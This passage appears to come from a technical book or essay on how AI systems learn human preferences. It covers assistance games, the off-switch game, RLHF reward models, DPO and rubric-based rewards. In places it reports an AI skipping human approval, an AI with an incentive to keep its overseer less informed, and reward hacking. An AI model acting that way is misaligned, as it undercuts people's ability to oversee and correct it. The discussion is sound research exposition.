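Structure can eliminate most of this communication. If the features are independent, a prior needs only 30 probabilities, and the parties can treat each feature as a separate task with two states. If the overall score is the average of the 30 separate scores, agreeing on each to within ε is enough. The bound then has D = 2 and M = n, so its largest term grows with n³. Going from 30 features to 60 multiplies n³ by 8, compared with about a billion for 2ⁿ. It also helps if only a few features affect the decision, as when two flights differ only in price and carrier.

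A language model trained on human writing probably starts with a prior closer to a person's, which makes ν smaller. That may not be enough, because with 30 unstructured features and ν = 0.001, Dν is still about a million. An AI could also adopt the human's probabilities whenever the two disagree, but it would then lose whatever it knew better than she did.

Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values, because the general lower limit grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Nayebi also recommends concentrating on the states where mistakes would do the most harm, because of a result about parties with limited computing power. If their priors differ only over one very rare state and they learn by drawing random samples, they need about 1/ν draws to find the difference, and 1/ν can grow exponentially with D. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in its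 reward, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. This is a strong conclusion to draw from worst cases built for particular methods, since someone who suspects where the rare state is can check it directly.

### Learning the code along the way

Nayebi's parties know what the announcements mean, but in the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human and the assistant have to work this out as they play. In each of T rounds, the human sees her current preference θ, which can change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and replies, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies chosen with hindsight.

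Even finding a good pair of policies is difficult. Suppose the human has two signals and six equally likely wishes, numbered 1 to 6. The assistant has three replies. The first satisfies wishes 1, 2 and 3, the second satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and the third satisfies 1, 2, 4 and 5. With two signals, the assistant can use only two of these replies. A program that starts with the reply that satisfies the most wishes will pick the third, and adding either of the others satisfies only five wishes in total. The best pair is the first two replies, which together satisfy all six.

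Here a program can check every pair, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of signals. Picking the most useful reply at each step is fast. With k signals, each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total, so after k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that total. This is less than 1/e, so this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best total. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast program can do it.

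Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that this covering problem is a special case of the assistance game. They conclude that no efficient learning method can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the best reward in the long run, assuming that two classes of computational problem are different, as most researchers believe. The limit comes from computing time rather than from what signals can convey, so in a small game a program can still find the best code by trying every one.

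Their own method reaches this limit. The human repeatedly computes a good pair of policies, one for her and one for the assistant, from the preferences she has had so far. She follows her own policy and changes it as rarely as possible. For each action she might take, the assistant runs a separate learning program to find the reply that earns the most. Over T rounds, their total reward is at most order T^(3/4) below 63 per cent of the best possible total. Most of this loss occurs because the assistant has to relearn its policy by trial and error whenever the human changes hers.

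If the two agree beforehand on a codebook that translates sequences of actions into policies for the assistant, she can spell out each change. The shortfall is then of order √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the average shortfall to 0.01 per round takes 10,000 rounds with the codebook and 100 million without it. It is not known whether any method can match the faster rate without a codebook.

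People who share a language already have something like this codebook, so the slower rate is pessimistic for conversations with a language model. The theoretical model is optimistic in other ways, since it assumes that the human follows an elaborate algorithm and that the assistant sees the true reward after every round, which no assistant can do with a real user. The guarantee also requires that the preferences don't react to what the players do. If an adversary can choose each new preference after seeing the play so far, then with three preferences and two signals it can make the players lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play.

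### When the AI has something to say too

In an assistance game, the human's reward parameter is the only private information. But the AI often has private information too, and this affects whether it should wait for the human's approval.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which an AI can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off. The AI and the human want the same outcome. In an earlier version, where the human knew everything the AI knew, an AI unsure of the human's preferences could always do as well as possible by waiting, provided the human was perfectly rational.

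In their main example, the AI has written code to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
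|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human must decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 she expects −1 and refuses, and on version 2.0 she expects 2 and approves, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She can then infer from the AI's waiting that the code is modern, so she can approve it on 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0.

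If the AI can tell her which type of code it has written, it can wait every time and she will approve only compatible code, for an average payoff of 2. If she can instead tell the AI which version she has, the AI can get the same average without ever waiting, but then the AI makes the final decision rather than her.

Garber and colleagues prove that adding messages never lowers the best possible payoff, because the players can always ignore the extra ones. But when the AI can't tell the human everything it knows, adding a message can make it defer less. For instance, suppose that the AI has one of three scripts and the human has one of three computers, with all nine combinations equally likely and these payoffs:

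| | Script X | Script Y | Script Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Computer 2 | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The best policies depend on how many different messages the AI can send:

- **No messages.** The AI always waits, and the human approves on computers 2 and 3. They earn 8/9 on average.
- **Two messages.** The AI uses one for script Y and the other for script Z, and runs script X without asking. They earn 11/9. If it also waited with X, it would have to reuse one of the messages, and the resulting confusion would reduce the average to 10/9.
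- **Three messages.** The AI names the script and always waits. They earn 12/9.

Deference therefore falls when a communication channel opens and recovers when the channel can carry enough information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the paper's full version, shows that a single extra message can take an AI from always deferring to almost never deferring. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in practice.

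In these games, an AI that acts without asking earns the human more reward, but that reward may not capture everything she cares about, so it could be worth giving up some of it to keep her in control. She can also do worse with more information if she ignores what the AI's decision to wait reveals, so the AI may have an incentive to keep her less informed.

### Preferences that are not finished

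All these models assume that there is a reward function to communicate. Some alignment researchers object that people don't have one. They think people have partial preferences that make sense in familiar situations, and that a complete reward function would have to be constructed from them.

A short conversation illustrates the objection. An AI asks someone what she really wants, she answers "money", and she says yes when it asks if she is sure. If she has a finished reward function and has just reported it, the AI should start maximising her money. If her answer only summarises how she thinks about ordinary life, the AI should ask about cases in which she has money without what usually accompanies it. For example, it could ask whether she would still want money if she could buy nothing with it and everyone despised her.

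One reply is that a sensible AI wouldn't treat her answer as final. Jeon and colleagues treat a stated reward as evidence about the intended one, and an AI with a realistic model of humans would know that people answer such questions with typical situations in mind. This would probably prevent the worst outcome in the example. But the AI would still interpret each answer as a noisy report of a fixed θ, and if she had never considered the case before, she would have no earlier opinion to report.

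An AI often doesn't need a complete reward function. By the test of Skalse and colleagues, a person's partial preferences are enough if every way of completing them leads to the same action. For example, an assistant can book a flight for someone who has never decided how much wealth is worth compared with friendship. Gaps in those preferences matter most when an AI acts on a large scale or in unfamiliar situations, where different ways of filling them would lead to different actions.

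Some models also allow for a human who is still learning her own preferences. In the 2019 assistive bandit model, she learns how good each option is only by trying it, and the assistant sees what she picks but not how much she liked it. Surprisingly, people who do better alone are not always easier to help in this model.

For example, suppose a traveller rebooks the same airline after a good trip and switches after a bad one. If one airline gives good trips 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, she will fly with the better one only two-thirds of the time, so 73 per cent of her trips will be good. But the assistant can infer from each booking how the previous trip went. After enough trips, it will know both airlines' records and can always book the better one, so 80 per cent of her trips will be good. Another traveller might try each airline five times and then settle on the one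 she preferred. Without help, she may do better than the first traveller, but the assistant learns only which airline she settled on and can't correct her if bad luck led her to the worse one.

In the assistive bandit, the human no longer has to know her reward function at the start, which resolves part of the objection. The model still assumes that the function exists and that experience will reveal it. That is reasonable for airlines but less so for careers or a society's use of a new technology, where what people come to value may depend on which option they try first. Their values may also depend on what the AI asks. An assistant that asks about being rich and despised could get a different final answer from one that asks about being poor and admired, and the human would have no earlier reward function that determined which answer was right.

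## From human comparisons to a fine-tuned language model

RLHF gives people very little room to say what they value, because each message is only a choice between two answers. Suppose that a traveller asks a language model how to get from the airport into London, and the model writes a short answer and a long one. An *annotator*, someone the company pays to judge answers, picks the short one. The company then uses her choice in three steps:

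1. It stores the choice with many others. Each record holds a prompt x, the answer the annotator preferred and the answer she rejected.
2. It fits a reward model, a neural network that gives a number r(x, y) to any answer y to the prompt x, so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.
3. It fine-tunes the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with.

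### What one comparison carries

A comparison is the simplest case of the Boltzmann choice that Jeon and colleagues use to interpret human behaviour. The AI doesn't have to guess what the person's options were, because she saw exactly two. The formula becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a gap between two rewards into a probability. Statisticians call this the *Bradley-Terry model*, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It has no rationality constant, because the scale of the scores can absorb it.

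If the better answer is ahead by 1, the annotator picks it 73 per cent of the time. We can measure what such a choice reveals in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose the AI knows that the gap is 1 but has no idea which answer is better. After seeing the choice, it is 73 per cent sure, which leaves

−0.73·log₂ 0.73 − 0.27·log₂ 0.27 ≈ 0.84 bits

of uncertainty. The choice therefore supplied about 0.16 bits. With a gap of 3 it would have supplied 0.72 bits, and with a gap of 0.1 only 0.002. If no gap were larger than 1, conveying the 19 bits that specify a player's preferences in the flight-booking game would take at least 116 comparisons, however well the AI chose the pairs.

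A comparison also doesn't show how a person values anything the two options have in common. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that has a rug. If a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and both end at the goal, her choice shows what she thinks of the rug but not whether she cares about the goal. A demonstration shows both, because she could have walked somewhere else. Jeon and colleagues also let a simulated robot request whichever type of feedback it expected to learn most from. Demonstrations were best at the start, and comparisons were best later, for refining its estimate of the reward. RLHF usually follows the same order, since the language model learns to copy good answers before anyone compares the answers it writes.

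### Fitting the reward model

The reward model starts with arbitrary scores, and training adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, the quantity to minimise is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives this formula, averaged over the whole dataset. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the preferred answer is ahead by 1, and rises to 1.31 if it is behind by 1. Each comparison pushes the scores apart with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so a choice that the model already expected has little effect.

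Now suppose that 100 annotators compare the short and long answers about the airport, and that 60 prefer the short one. If the reward model currently gives the short answer a probability p of winning, the 60 push the gap up with a total force of 60(1 − p) and the other 40 push it down with a force of 40p. The forces balance at p = 0.6, so the fitted gap is

ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

This reward model matches the annotators' 60/40 split exactly. The Bradley-Terry formula models the annotators as one person who slightly prefers the short answer and chooses it six times in ten. But it may be that 60 of them always pick the short answer and 40 always pick the long one, and the fitted gap would be the same.

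### Fine-tuning the language model

Let π₀ be the language model before this stage and π the one in training, so that π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with y. The company looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

where both averages are over answers written by π. The second average is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they separate. Its weight β sets the strength of the KL penalty. It is unrelated to the rationality constant, which researchers happen to write with the same letter.

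We can find the best policy without any calculus. The objective is equal to

−β·E[log(π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The expression π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) gives every possible answer a positive weight. Dividing these weights by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution, π\*. The objective then becomes β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Training can't change the first term, and the divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is to make π equal to π\*:

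π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π\* multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. A small β makes this factor grow faster with reward, and a large β keeps the model close to the original. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning therefore approximates π\* by having the model write answers, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

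*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, we can rearrange the formula to recover the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β·log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the loss for comparisons gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

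−log σ(β·log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)))

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to optimise the same objective as existing RLHF. The fine-tuned model still implies a reward for each answer, measured by how much training has raised that answer's probability. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer the short answer, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' implied rewards is ln 1.5, as before.

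### How 60 per cent becomes 98

Suppose that the original model was equally likely to give the short answer or the long one, and that β = 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of the short answer by

exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

The fine-tuned model therefore gives the short answer about 98 per cent of the time. Four annotators in ten preferred the long answer, but only about one traveller in 60 will get it. Other splits and penalties give these results:

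| Annotators who prefer the short answer | Short answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

With no penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty to address this problem, under which the model gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. In the table, the ordinary KL penalty also does this at β = 1, but only because the original model gave each answer equally often. If it had given the short answer 20 per cent of the time, the same training would have raised that to 27 per cent.

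Matching the annotators may not be an improvement for someone who wants directions. If 60 per cent of travellers want short answers, a model that always gives short answers satisfies 60 per cent of travellers. A model that gives short answers at random 60 per cent of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent. If a model can't tell travellers apart, and they all gain equally from getting the length they prefer, almost always giving the majority's preferred length is close to the best policy. The case for matching is stronger for questions of opinion, where a model that repeats the majority view to everybody hides the disagreement. The 2024 paper limits its proposal to prompts that have no single correct answer.

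### The people behind the average

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator is or which instructions she was following. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps American students apply to college. Students from poorer families badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a government aid programme, but most of the customers who give feedback come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

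Suppose that 80 per cent of the customers are richer and lose 1 unit of reward when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the others gain 10. Mentioning it therefore raises the average reward by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80 per cent of the comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out, so the fitted reward is ln 4 lower for mentioning the grant than for leaving it out. With β = 0.1, a chatbot that mentioned the grant in half its answers before fine-tuning mentions it in about one in a million afterwards.

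Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that it beats another. With only two answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote, but with three it may not. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer a short answer, then a medium one, then a long one, while 40 per cent prefer medium, then long, then short. The short answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. The medium answer wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with the short one and all of its comparisons with the long one, for an average of 70 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks the medium answer first, although most annotators prefer the short one.

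As with other uses of the Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent pretended to like the medium answer least, its average would drop to 40 per cent and the short answer would come first. An annotator who works this out has a reason to send a false message, and the reward model is trained as if every message were sincere.

The learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's tastes vary by the same random amount around every answer. The two rankings can differ in cases like the Pell Grant example, where a few people care far more than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average reward, because a comparison doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. They also warn that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

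### Keeping the disagreement

Distributional preference learning trains a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores, with a probability for each score. Answers that people disagree about get a wide range. The width measures this disagreement, which more data won't remove, rather than the model's uncertainty about what people think.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The data normally go into a single reward model, with no label showing which criterion each annotator used. The method detected the mixture. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

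The mixture affects safety. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, and a harmful answer to one often looks very helpful. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two harmless answers was more helpful.

| Reward model and training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
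|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the value at the bottom 1 per cent of an answer's range, so it penalises answers that some annotators would have strongly disliked. It roughly halved the ordinary model's failures but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. The average score did worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came entirely from caution. The experiment tested the reward models but did not use them to fine-tune a language model.

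Caution suits conflicts between helpfulness and harm, because a refusal is usually safer than a dangerous answer. It is less useful when travellers disagree about how long an answer should be. A distributional model can represent that disagreement, and a cautious one might favour a medium length that nobody hates. To give each traveller the length she wants, the reward model would need a further input describing what kind of person is asking, and somebody would have to supply it.

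### What the reward model leaves out

An ordinary reward model also does not record how much evidence it was fitted to. The fitted gap is ln 1.5 whether three annotators out of five prefer the short answer or 600,000 out of a million do, and in both cases the fine-tuned model gives the short answer 98 per cent of the time. But with only five annotators, the chance that most people prefer the short answer is just 66 per cent, if every possible split in the population was equally likely beforehand. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes reward modelling as picking the single most probable reward function, on the assumption that one human reward function underlies all the feedback. The full Bayesian update of Jeon and colleagues would keep a probability for every candidate function, but they note that this is often too hard to compute, and that methods using neural networks use the best single estimate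 instead.

The loss matters most when new evidence arrives. An assistant that still holds a belief about the person it is talking to might start out 60 per cent confident that she wants short answers. If she then picks a long answer over a short one, and their rewards for her differ by 1, its confidence falls to 36 per cent and it switches to long answers. An assistant that treated the fine-tuned model's 98 per cent as a belief would need five such choices before it switched.

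Real language models are more flexible than this, because the prompt x includes the conversation so far. A follow-up such as "Please give me more detail" creates a new prompt with its own best answer, and training can teach the model to respond to it. But the model adapts only as far as training on the comparisons rewarded it for adapting. An assistant in an assistance game has a reason to pick up weaker hints, because its reward depends on what this particular person wants.

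The record of a choice doesn't include the reason for it either. The annotator may have preferred the short answer because it was clearer, because she was tired, or because the long one had a mistake in its last line. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which annotators who believed that their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. Those annotators were being pedagogic, but the Bradley-Terry formula models their choices as literal reports of which answer they like.

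Jeon and colleagues point out that if a person can choose between comparing, correcting and switching a robot off, the kind of feedback she chooses is also evidence. Someone who switches the robot off when she could have corrected it probably thought that a correction wouldn't be enough. An annotator whose screen offers only two buttons can't provide this evidence.

### The reward model as an imagined listener

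In RLHF, the annotator speaks and the AI listens. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, reverses the roles and treats the fine-tuned language model as the speaker. In the Rational Speech Acts framework, a speaker picks her words by imagining how a listener will take them. Nguyen's *bounded* speaker can't consider every possible sentence, so she starts from the ones that come to mind easily and favours those that the imagined listener would understand as intended:

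S(u | z, c) ∝ S_base(u | z, c)·L(z | u, c)

Here, u is the utterance, z is the speaker's intention (such as "write a short, accurate summary") and c is the context (such as the article to summarise). S_base gives the probability that u comes to mind, and L is the imagined listener's belief that z was the intention.

This is the formula for the fine-tuned policy if S_base is the original language model and L is proportional to exp(r/β). RLHF therefore trains a language model to talk like a speaker whose imagined listener is the reward model. Nguyen compares this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. Checking candidate sentences against a listener is slow, and fine-tuning trains the model to give the resulting answers immediately.

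The reward model is a crude model of a listener. A real listener might interpret a sentence in many ways, but the reward model only rates how well it serves the one intended purpose. If a summary scores 6 out of 10, we can't tell from the score whether it is too long or inaccurate. The reward model also predicts only a person's immediate judgement, and someone can like a recipe when they read it but get ill from eating the food. Nguyen adds that a fine-tuned model may still learn to reason about such things from the human writing in its training data.

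The equivalence is exact, but it is not evidence that the model thinks about its audience, because exponentiating any reward function, even one that only counts words, produces an "imagined listener". In the airport example, the imagined listener mildly prefers short answers, which may not be true of any of the 100 annotators.

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) extended Nguyen's formula to several speakers and tested how well language models communicate. Three models each saw one side of a block structure and had to tell a fourth how to build it. Across 15 models, stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to better coordination, and clearer messages from each speaker didn't guarantee a better structure. Preference training may not teach coordination, since it rewards answers that people like and never requires a model to work out what its partners already know.

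### Which values survive the training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a related model of speech to measure what preference training changes. In their test, a speaker must comment on a friend's cake, poem or presentation. The speaker's real opinion is between one and five stars, and the speaker can choose from four descriptive words and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to call it something like "not amazing".

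The underlying model assumes a Boltzmann choice among the eight phrases, with the value of a phrase given by

ω_inf·(information) + ω_soc·(kindness) + ω_pre·(impression)

The information term is high when a listener would infer the speaker's true opinion, and the kindness term is high when the listener would infer a good review. The impression term rewards the speaker for appearing to strike a particular balance between the two, on a scale from purely kind (0) to purely informative (1). Murthy and colleagues collected a language model's choices and inferred the weights on the three terms and the balance that best explained those choices.

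They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of two datasets with each of two methods, for a total of eight runs. The datasets were HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which contains AI-generated feedback that favours following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. The methods were DPO and PPO, and the PPO runs used a separate reward model. They repeated the test at regular points during training.

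Roughly as one would expect, UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on kindness. Most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter of training. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama in every combination of dataset and method, and training didn't make the two models' weights converge.

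The formula for the fine-tuned policy suggests why, since it multiplies the old probabilities rather than replacing them. Suppose that 51 per cent of annotators prefer the short answer and β = 0.1. A model that gave the short answer 80 per cent of the time before training will give it 86 per cent of the time afterwards, while one that started at 20 per cent will rise only to 27 per cent. When annotators are nearly evenly divided, their preferences provide a weak signal, and the result depends largely on the starting model.

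The study probably understates the effect of the feedback. Each run went through its data only once, and all the PPO runs used the same reward model, which had learned from parts of both datasets. Sharing a reward model may be why their balance between kindness and information ended up nearly the same, at about 0.7. The models were small, and picking one of eight phrases about a cake is a narrow test of a model's values.

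### Teaching people to answer as the formula assumes

When people's answers don't fit the formula, researchers usually change the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people turn their reward functions into choices, without altering the reward functions themselves.

The formula is most likely to fail when people compare sequences of actions. In the experiments, people compared short stretches of driving on a grid, where each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. On the first path, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. On the second, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. These totals are the paths' *partial returns*, and someone who judges by them prefers the first path. But the first path leaves the vehicle 13 moves from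 the goal, and the second leaves it seven away. Even if the vehicle then drives straight to the goal, the first path ends 5 points below the best possible total, while the second matches it. This shortfall is the path's *regret*, and someone who judges by regret prefers the second path.

Most RLHF algorithms assume that people judge by partial return. Earlier work by Knox and colleagues found that regret describes people's choices better. An algorithm that assumes the wrong one will misread the annotators, even if they make no mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the true point values, so that they could check how well each set of choices fitted each assumption, and whether the reward function learned from them led to good driving. They tried three ways of influencing people:

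- **Showing the numbers.** About 40 people in each group saw either the partial return or the regret of each path while they chose. Nobody told them to use it, but their choices moved significantly towards the number on the screen, and the learned reward functions improved. This only proves that people can be influenced, since a company that could compute these numbers would already know the reward function.
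- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to work out one of the two quantities. Their choices in the same game fitted the target significantly better. When they moved to a new game with different rewards, the training in partial return still had an effect, but the training in regret did not, probably because it was tiring to calculate.
- **Rewording the question.** The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" For nine people the experimenters replaced it with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for nine others with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first rewording had a small but significant effect on people's choices. The second did not, although the learned reward functions were better in both cases.

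Better conformity didn't always produce a better reward function. People trained in partial return followed it closely in the original game, yet the algorithm learned worse rewards from them than from untrained people. The paper's explanation is that several reward functions can fit the same choices. Its conclusion states that all the training improved the learned rewards, but its results contradict this.

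Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the experimenters asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider where each path was likely to lead. Instead, the question moved their choices significantly towards regret.

For a single answer from a chatbot, the two assumptions make almost the same predictions, so this work has little bearing on the airport example. It matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks, where an annotator compares two long sequences of steps. If one agent makes a reckless decision and gets lucky while another makes a sensible one and doesn't, she needs to know whether the company is asking about the result or the decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking both questions and labelling the answers. In their example, an AI learns from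 partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret that buying the ticket was a mistake.

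## Written principles and rubrics as the reward

An annotator who picks the shorter of two answers about the airport cannot record why. A company can instead write down what a good answer should do and have a second language model, the *grader*, check each answer against that text. The grader's score then replaces the learned reward r(x, y) in fine-tuning.

### From a principle to a number

Suppose the company's principle is "give travellers enough to make the trip without asking again". This is too vague to score consistently, so someone, often another language model, turns it into a rubric for the question about getting into London:

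| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names a specific train or bus | 3 |
| Gives the fare | 2 |
| Gives the time of the last departure | 1 |
| Recommends a service that doesn't run | −4 |

The model in training recommends the express train and says that a ticket costs "around £20", but leaves out the last departure. For each criterion k, the grader returns a verdict g_k, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for turning these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

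R = [Σ₊ w_k·g_k + Σ₋ |w_k|·(1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|

The first sum covers the criteria with positive weights and the second covers those with negative weights, so avoiding mistakes also adds to an answer's score. This answer's score is (3 + 2 + 0 + 4)/10 = 0.9.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. An answer with no information still earns 0.4 for not recommending a service that doesn't run. This does no harm, because most other answers also earn that 0.4 and training uses only the differences between rewards.

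The grader also has to decide whether "around £20" counts as giving the fare. If the grader decides it doesn't, the answer's reward drops to 0.7 and the group's average to 0.65, so the answer's lead over the average shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05.

Adding up points can also hide differences between answers. An answer that only names the train scores 0.7, the same as one that gives a fare and a departure time without naming the train, though the second answer is no use to the traveller. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the verdicts as evidence about an answer's quality, much as an examiner treats marks on separate questions. A neural network reads each criterion and predicts how hard it is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, so the reward depends on which criteria an answer met as well as how many.

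### What a sentence can carry

In the flight-booking game, a sentence that states which of five possible values a weight has conveys log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. About 15 comparisons between answers whose rewards differ by 1 would convey the same amount.

A rubric can also express how strongly people feel. For the college chatbot, the author could give mentioning the Pell Grant a weight of 10 because poorer students badly need it, or reward it only when a student mentions money problems. But she has to know about those students first, and setting the weight well depends on guessing correctly how much they need the grant.

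People can read a text and object to it, which they can't easily do with the numbers inside a reward model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked over 1,000 people around the world how the company's models should behave and compared their views with its written guidelines. The views mostly matched the guidelines, and OpenAI changed the guidelines in response to some of the disagreements.

### From constitutions to checklists

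Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI* in 2022. A language model criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of principles, then learned to write the revised versions directly. It also judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and Anthropic trained a reward model on those judgements. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*.

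OpenAI followed in 2024 with *rule-based rewards*. A grader checked answers for small, specific properties, such as whether a refusal contained an apology or a judgemental remark, and OpenAI added a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary reward. Later that year it published *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model the text of the safety rules so that it can reason about them before answering. A grader given the rules then scores the answers.

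These methods applied a fixed set of principles or rules to many prompts. In more recent work, researchers often write a new rubric for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats training on problems with checkable answers as a special case of training with rubrics, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using checkable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either kind of reward alone.

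*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends that each requirement be objective and cover only one aspect of quality, on the grounds that rewarding a bad answer often damages training more than failing a good one. In the paper's comparison, a language model wrote more natural checklists when it saw only the user's instruction. GPT-4o, judging blind, rated the checklists as more objective and better overall when the model writing them had also seen some candidate answers.

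Another approach is to train one grader to apply any principle. The grader in *RewardAnything* (2025) receives a principle, a prompt and several answers, and writes out its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. Training rewards it for matching reference rankings made under many principles, in the hope that it will also handle new ones. Such a grader could rank the short airport answer first under "be brief" and last under "leave nothing out", whereas an ordinary reward model has one ranking built in.

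### A small training run

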